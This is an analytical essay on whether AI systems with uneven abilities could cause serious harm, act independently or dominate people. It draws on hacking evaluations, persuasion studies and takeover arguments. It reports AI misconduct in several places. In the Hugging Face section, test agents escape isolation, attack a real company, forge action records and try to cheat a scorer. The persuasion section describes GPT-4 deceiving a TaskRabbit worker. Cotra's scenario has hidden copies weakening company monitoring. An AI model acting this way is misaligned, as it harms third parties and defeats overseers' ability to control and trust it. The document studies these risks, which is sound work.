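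The grant manager's knowledge is a similar case. Laboratory research could not reveal whom to phone at Georgetown, but a system that worked there for months and remembered what happened could find out as she did. Much therefore depends on long-term memory, which Khoja and Hiscott think requires a breakthrough on the scale of the first reasoning models. They think most other gaps need only ordinary engineering.

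Adversaries are a more persistent obstacle, because they can improve too and may have AI systems of their own. KataGo still lost to new attacks after nine rounds of training against old ones. But people are also easy to deceive, so a system could remain vulnerable to tricks without being worse than a human in the same job. Physical work is slow to improve because robots have to be built, while better software can be copied in minutes.

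Khoja estimates a 50% chance that a company will release a model scoring above 95% on the Hendrycks test by the end of 2028, and an 80% chance by the end of 2030. In a later note on the article with Hiscott, he said newer models had made him more confident. He helped design the test, so he knows its contents well but may also overrate its importance. His forecast is compatible with Toner's view because the test leaves out physical skills and doesn't measure how well a system withstands deliberate attack.

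The two sides disagree less about the long run than they first appear to. Toner accepts that AI could eventually outperform people at most or all things, and that it could be very disruptive well before then. Her main concern is the order in which abilities arrive and how long the gaps between them last. AI abilities could also remain uneven after people have lost every advantage. For example, a system that scores −1 and +1 on two tasks has a jaggedness index of 1. A system that scores +1 and +3 has the same index, even though it is better than the average person at both tasks.

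## Judging whether an uneven AI could gain power over people

An uneven AI system would need fewer strong abilities to cause serious harm than to survive for long without human support. Dominance would take more than either, because the system would have to gain power over people while they lost their power over it.

"Human-level AI" is a poor threshold for any of these outcomes. Coey argues that waiting for an uneven system's worst ability to reach that level is incautious. A system could also reach the threshold before it has much effect. One exactly as good as a human researcher, and as expensive to run, would add one researcher to a field of many thousands. It would matter much more if it were also fast, cheap and easy to copy, but those are strengths above human level.

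### Proposals for the decisive abilities

Bostrom's 2014 book lists six abilities that would help an AI system take control of the world. *Superintelligence 8*, a reading-group guide to the book, summarizes these "superpowers":

- intelligence amplification, for making itself more intelligent
- strategizing, for reaching distant goals against opposition
- social manipulation, for winning support and escaping human control
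- hacking, for stealing money and computing power
- technology research, for creating weapons and surveillance
- economic productivity, for earning money

An ability counts as a superpower only if it substantially exceeds the combined ability of the rest of civilization, so beating the best human expert isn't enough. But Bostrom thinks a system could start with a few narrow skills and use them to develop others. For example, a system that was very good at AI research could give itself social skills.

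Some of these conversions depend on people's cooperation. In the discussion below the guide, one reader worries about a trading program that wins a large share of the world's wealth. Another answers that governments would shut down the stock markets before letting one trader become that dominant. The second reader is probably right about a case this visible, since money gives power only while people accept it. Intelligence amplification depends less on people's consent, although it still requires chips and electricity that people control.

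The guide also reports Bostrom's view that an agent strong in only a few narrow areas could take over much of the accessible universe. That claim is about a patient, internally coordinated agent with no opponents, so it doesn't show that the same strengths would defeat people who resist.

*Not all capabilities will be created equal* (2025) proposes watching specifically for "strategically superhuman" agents, which are better than the best groups of humans at real-world strategic action. This includes predicting how people and organizations will behave, persuading them, building coalitions, and planning and gathering resources over years. The essay predicts no existential risk from AI agents until they are at least at human level in strategy. It doesn't matter if a system is bad at physically solving a Rubik's Cube, because it can pay or persuade someone to do it.

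The proposal focuses on the right kind of ability, but it is hard to use as a warning. Its author explains in a reply to a commenter that an agent counts as strategically superhuman only if it has the resources to rival the most capable human groups, so an agent on a laptop with no money does not qualify, however well it reasons. An agent that met this definition would already hold a great deal of power, which is close to the outcome the definition was supposed to predict. A useful warning would have to be based on an agent's skill, measured before it has resources.

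AI developers mostly set separate thresholds for separate dangers. The 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its rules for handling dangerous capabilities, covers biology and chemistry, hacking, and AI self-improvement, each with a "High" and a "Critical" level. A model is High in biology if it gives novices meaningful help in making known biological threats. It is Critical in hacking if, for example, it can devise and carry out new attacks on well-protected targets given only a general goal. One sign that it is Critical in self-improvement is that a generation's worth of AI progress takes a fifth of the time it took in 2024.

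Separate thresholds work better when a person uses the system and supplies whatever it lacks than when the system acts alone. Morris and colleagues point out that complex catastrophic acts rarely depend on one narrow skill, and recommend tracking a system's general ability as well as its peaks. None of OpenAI's three categories measures long-term strategy, which Bostrom and the 2025 essay both describe as decisive.

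### Hacking

Hacking provides the best evidence of a rapidly growing AI strength. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) builds simulated computer networks, called cyber ranges, and instructs advanced models to take them over. One range, The Last Ones, takes 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that in April 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish it, in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed an average of 22 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model.

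A month later, a newer version of the same model finished the range in 6 of 10 attempts, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*. It also finished a second range, Cooling Tower, in 3 of 10. Both ranges were small networks without defenders. AISI had already given the models access to them, and in the April test there was no penalty for setting off an alarm.

AISI then spent five months designing, building and securing a harder range, Zero Energy, with stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on December 1, reports that both of these OpenAI models gained control of the network whenever a run went to completion. GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model, never managed it. According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), GPT-6.2 Astra took a median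 of 15.4 hours and cost $168, while GPT-6 Astra took 42.6 hours and cost $429. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) gives "just over five hours" for GPT-6.2 Astra, which may refer to a single run.

The models formed hypotheses, tested them with experiments and built their own tools, behavior AISI had not seen on its earlier ranges. But AISI had turned off the safeguards that normally stop the models from helping with attacks. The network had automated protection but no team, human or AI, to respond to an intrusion, and some standard Windows defenses were off. An error in setting up the range also gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended.

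The Jakarta Post quotes AISI's warning to read the results as "a floor, not a ceiling". Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre cautions in Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* that the results don't prove AI can reliably break into any hardened organization or avoid a capable security team. The two warnings are compatible, because more money or better tools might well improve the models' results on this network, but AISI has not shown how they would do against active defenders.

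Another test suggests that the difference is large. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the security company Irregular, reports that the model's average success rate on simulated network attacks was 100%, up from 94% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Its success rate on evasion was 52%, up from 51%. Astra did not succeed against fully hardened targets. It had improved at breaking in but hardly at all at avoiding detection, which matters more for a system that has to keep running after an attack.

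OpenAI's *Path to Astra* adds that Astra scored 100% on a test of attacks on known software flaws. OpenAI worried that Astra had seen some of the material in training, so it built a second test from 20 recently disclosed flaws. Astra again did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol, and it found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. These are OpenAI's own results, but they make memorization an unlikely explanation for most of the improvement.

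### Persuasion

In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI could change people's minds more effectively than skilled human persuaders. Their four experiments covered 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy from 0 to 100, had a text conversation with a persuader, and rated the policy again. They did not know whether the persuader was human or AI. A control group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic.

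| Persuader | Change in agreement compared with control |
|---|---|
| Ordinary members of the public | 4.7 points |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 points |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 points |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 points |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 points |
| AI (first two experiments) | 13.9 points |

The human debaters, who included four world champions, chose the policies, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. For the second experiment, they practiced against the AI that had beaten them and saw what it would have written in their place. This coaching narrowed the gap, but the debaters' own scores improved too little to rule out chance.

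Most of the AI's advantage seems to have come from speed. It wrote 294 words per reply in under a second, while the debaters wrote 54 in about 95 seconds. When Hackenburg and colleagues held the AI to roughly human length and speed, it only tied with the coached debaters, and the number of checkable claims it made per conversation fell from about 37 to 12. Across all the persuaders, the number of claims predicted the change in opinion better than the number of accurate claims did. So an AI system could outdo the best debaters by saying much more in the same time, even if each line were no more persuasive than theirs.

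In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Compared with the control group, the AI increased the average gift by 21.3 pence, while canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity increased it by 6.6 pence.

When the researchers contacted participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations about policy, the AI's effect on opinion had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 to 0.4, which was no longer detectable. Neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation. A system trying to build a lasting political movement would therefore need to keep talking to its supporters, which is possible for a chatbot that people consult every day but hard for one they use only once.

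It wouldn't matter if the effect faded for other purposes, such as getting someone to hand over a password or approve a payment, because that person needs to be persuaded only once. The study is weak evidence about such cases, because participants were paid volunteers talking to strangers about matters in which they had little at stake. People who guard something valuable have more reason to be suspicious and can ask a colleague before acting.

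### Research

AI might speed up AI research, and so help fix its own weaknesses, well before it could do all of the research itself. Morris and colleagues note that much machine-learning research is slowed by the engineering needed to run experiments, so a system excellent at programming could help even if its research ideas were poor.

The part it cannot do limits the gain. If a share *s* of a project's time is work that AI cannot speed up, and AI makes the rest *k* times faster, the whole project becomes faster by a factor of

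1 / (*s* + (1 − *s*)/*k*)

If people's judgment takes up 20% of a project's time and AI does the rest ten times faster, the project goes 1 / (0.2 + 0.08), or about 3.6, times as fast. Even if the AI's part took no time, the project could go at most 5 times as fast. OpenAI treats progress in a fifth of the time as a sign of Critical self-improvement. In this model, a project cannot speed up that much while more than 20% of the original work still proceeds at human speed.

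The model assumes that the work stays the same, but a system with poor judgment about which idea to pursue might try all of them, as chess programs made up for crude judgment with calculation. Trying everything would work best when experiments are cheap. Training a large AI model is expensive, so a laboratory can't test every idea at full scale.

The models' behavior on Zero Energy shows that they can do original research in computer security. But success at hacking is only limited evidence that they could direct an AI research program, because an attack either gets in or fails, while AI research also involves choosing questions whose value may not be clear for months.

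### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI systems worked together outside the limits of a test. OpenAI was testing tens of thousands of AI agents, which are programs that take many steps on their own, on a set of hacking tasks called ExploitGym. Some of the tasks were impossible by mistake. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another, found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files over the next five days. About 700 of them attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, and ran their own code on its servers.

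METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the automatic scorer worked so they could cheat on their tasks. The agents recognized that the attack was outside their assignment. Most joined anyway because they thought it would help the group's research and were generally inclined to help other agents.

The attack required hacking skill, but cooperation added a great deal. One agent acted as coordinator and sent about 10% of all work assignments during its active periods. Some agents had little time left, and others recruited them for experiments that would probably ruin their own tasks but produce information for the rest. Projects continued after the agents that began them had stopped. METR thinks the group reached milestones that a single agent of similar ability could not have reached even with a long time to work. This supports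 the view that many copies sharing what they learn can be more dangerous than their individual abilities suggest.

The agents' strategy was much worse than their hacking. Within hours of setting up their message board, they had worked out how to produce the correct answer to any of the tasks. They held back because they believed the scorer would also check how they had obtained it. Hundreds of agents therefore spent days on increasingly ambitious projects to get around this check, including an attack on a real company. As far as METR could tell, OpenAI had not included any such check, so the agents could have just submitted the answers.

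By July 13, when METR's account ends, the agents had not found a general way to fool the scorer. About 7% of the transcripts METR examined contained false records of some actions, but these seemed to be small trials, and METR found no sign that any agent had erased its past record. The agents also still depended on computing power that OpenAI supplied. A large share of them stopped at about the same time early on July 12, and METR does not know why. Hugging Face cut off their access the next day.

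The inquiry's three investigators had only six days at OpenAI with about 1,300 very long transcripts, and they relied on AI agents to read most of the material. OpenAI could remove confidential information from the report, though METR states that nothing important to its conclusions was removed without a note. The agents under investigation also intruded into OpenAI's own systems. That intrusion continued after July 13 and was outside the scope of the inquiry, so those agents may have achieved more than the report covers.

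Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, gives her personal view in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*. She writes that, compared with the cheating known six months earlier, the incident "feels like it's more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover". She expects that within six months the most advanced agents will probably be able to keep a hidden group of copies running inside an AI company. Such a group could weaken the company's monitoring and draw in newer models. It could eventually control the company's work, and by then governments and armies might depend on the company's systems.

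A figure like 50% is hard to interpret when nobody knows how long the remaining steps would take. One commenter suggests these agents were just trying very hard to complete their task. That may be true, but it is only partly reassuring, since a company suffers the same damage whatever the attacker's purpose. Cotra's comparison is more convincing about what agents are willing to do than about what they can do. She also observes that these agents were trying to fool a scorer and made little effort to hide from people, so the incident is a poor test of how well agents could hide if they tried.

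### Strategy, reliability and physical work

The attack lasted days, but gaining and keeping power usually takes years. Over that time, a system would have to remember what it had promised and to whom, notice when its assumptions were wrong, and change its plans as people reacted. The Hugging Face agents passed on knowledge for several days, but they never discovered their basic mistake about the scorer.

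Reliability also matters more as a project gets longer. If a hidden system has a 1% chance each day of making a mistake that exposes it, it has about a 2.5% chance of lasting a year, since 0.99³⁶⁵ ≈ 0.025. At a daily risk of 0.1%, the chance is about 69%. An AI that completes a cyber range in 3 out of 10 attempts is alarming for computer security, where one success may be enough, but it would be far too unreliable to survive in secret.

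An AI system depends on physical work such as running power stations, replacing failed equipment and making new chips, and robots do little of this without people. The system could try to fill this gap by hiring, persuading or deceiving people.

There are documented cases of people helping an AI system or acting on what one produced:

- In 2023 OpenAI reported that an early version of GPT-4 had got a worker on the website TaskRabbit to solve a puzzle meant to keep out bots. It falsely claimed to have a vision impairment when the worker asked whether it was a robot. The test was less independent than it sounds, because a researcher carried out the model's actions and gave it hints.
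- In 2024 an employee of the engineering firm Arup in Hong Kong sent about $25 million to criminals after a video call with AI-generated versions of colleagues. The criminals planned the fraud and kept the money.
- In August 2025 OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT and restored it for paying users within days, after many of them protested. Some were deeply attached to it. Nothing suggests that the model planned this, but it shows that people will sometimes defend a system without being asked.

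These cases involve small tasks, a single deception or unprompted loyalty, and none shows an AI system directing people for months toward a goal of its own. But large groups of people can work on a project without understanding it. During the Second World War, tens of thousands of workers at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, helped enrich uranium, and most didn't know it was for an atomic bomb. The government could pay them, guard the site and prosecute anyone who talked. An AI system would need money and a convincing front to get the same obedience, though it might have both if it were already running a legitimate business.

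An AI system could more easily rely on people for physical work than for strategy. A technician who replaces a hard drive doesn't need to know what the computer is for, but a strategist has to know the aim and judge whether the plan is working. A human strategist could therefore expose the plan or take it over. When a child inherited a throne, the regent who made the decisions often held the real power. If an AI system relied on a person for its strategy, the situation would be more accurately described as a person gaining power with the help of AI.

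Reliability falls between the two. People can check an AI system's work and correct its errors, as they do in ordinary jobs, but only if they can see what it is doing. Copies of the system can check each other's work without anyone else knowing, though they may miss the same errors. In the Hugging Face incident, hundreds of agents accepted the same false belief about the scorer.

### Objections to comparing people with gorillas

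In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor object to comparing an AI system with an unaided human brain. They argue that modern people have much the same biology as their distant ancestors but far more power, because of their knowledge, tools and institutions, and that AI is another such tool, so it should increase human power too. Their argument agrees with the evidence on how humans became dominant, and it is a strong objection to treating intelligence and power as the same thing.

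But a tool increases the power of whoever controls it. The agents that attacked Hugging Face ran on OpenAI's computers, and for several days OpenAI did not control what they did. Narayanan and Kapoor could fairly answer that this is a reason to keep AI systems under better control, which is the policy they favor. Their objection then depends on people succeeding in controlling those systems.

They also predicted that AI would not do much better than trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests. The donation result is some evidence against this, but giving away part of a £1 bonus is a very small sacrifice.

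A related objection in the comments on *Not all capabilities will be created equal* is that an AI system would have to outdo people who have AI systems of their own, and those people would become harder to outdo as their systems improved. The essay's author accepts that people might stay ahead this way but doesn't count on it, because an AI system could use many of the same aids. This contest would differ from any between people and animals, because animals have never had human allies with weapons and plans of their own.

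The objection works only if people's AI systems are loyal and capable enough. The Hugging Face incident gives reason to doubt their loyalty. Of the 533 agents that had been on the message board for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90% quickly joined in. The evidence on capability is mixed. METR's investigators used GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models in OpenAI's experiment, to analyze more material than they could have read themselves. It helped them work out what had happened, but it missed some of the false records that agents had created.

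Morris and colleagues make the best argument that an AI's unevenness protects people. A very uneven system may lack the breadth to carry out a complex plan across several fields, so it would have to keep asking people for help. They think it arguably poses less risk of escaping control than a system with even abilities, but they call for research to test this. They also warn that unevenness could cause accidents if a system has extraordinary technical skill but little common sense.

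An AI's dependence on human help protects people only if the helpers can recognize the danger and refuse. One electrician's refusal would hardly matter because there are millions of others, but a refusal by one of the few companies that can make advanced chips could stop the system. The protection is therefore strongest where few people can do the work and they know who it is for.

Bostrom attributes the human rise to a fairly small increase in brain size. Computer scientist Ernest Davis, quoted in *Superintelligence 8*, objects that a much larger increase before humans appeared brought no comparable power. He asks whether a supercomputer might be to a human as an elephant is to a mouse, with a much bigger brain but little control. Davis is right that a better brain doesn't guarantee power, but elephants aren't a close comparison for AI systems because they have no written knowledge to learn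 from and can't copy what they know into another elephant.

The largest difference between people and gorillas may be foresight. People can anticipate AI systems, test them, decide what they can access and turn them off. For example, AISI paused its highest-risk hacking tests after its own test agents took sustained action against real people. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that AISI tightened internet access and added live monitoring before it resumed most testing in the fall.

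Foresight helps only as far as people act on it in time. AISI exists to anticipate such dangers, yet its agents acted against real people, and The Jakarta Post reports that the speed of progress caught AISI off guard. OpenAI knew it was testing agents for hacking skill and meant to isolate them. Humans have a large advantage over gorillas, but these failures occurred among the people best placed to use it. Companies and governments also compete, so one that sees a danger may still go ahead for fear that a rival will.

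### Harm, independence and dominance

One strong ability can be enough for serious harm. Transformer's *AI doesn't need to be general to be dangerous* gives the example of an expert who wants to make a biological weapon and needs only a model that is good at biology. The expert supplies the plan, the laboratory and the persistence. The article claims that loss of control does require general intelligence. That is plausible for a permanent loss, but the Hugging Face agents escaped OpenAI's control for a few days with much less.

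| Outcome | Abilities needed | Evidence by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Serious harm | One strong ability, such as hacking, and access to a target; a person may supply the rest | Agents broke into a real company, and models took over a hardened test network |
| Lasting independence | Getting computers and money, staying hidden or hard to shut down, and correcting errors for months | Agents cooperated for days but used OpenAI's computers; evasion hardly improved in Irregular's tests |
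| Dominance | Lasting independence or people's dependence, strategy against organized opponents, and control of physical force or essential services | Persuasion above expert level in short text conversations; no comparable result for strategy |

The last two rows arguably describe an AI system that has to survive as a fugitive. A system that people rely on wouldn't need to hide or steal, because they would provide its electricity, repairs and money. It would also need less physical ability if soldiers, officials and machines already followed its instructions. This is the later part of the path Cotra describes, where uneven abilities would be the smallest obstacle. The system would still need good enough strategy to keep people from withdrawing their support once they saw that it was gaining power over them.

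People could also use an uneven AI system to dominate other people. Hackenburg and colleagues warn that if AI wins contests of persuasion, influence may go to the companies that build it, since they can decide which positions it argues for. Human leaders already have long-term strategy, loyal staff and legal authority, which AI systems have not been shown to have. A government or company that added superhuman hacking and persuasion to these would not need to wait for AI to overcome its weaknesses.
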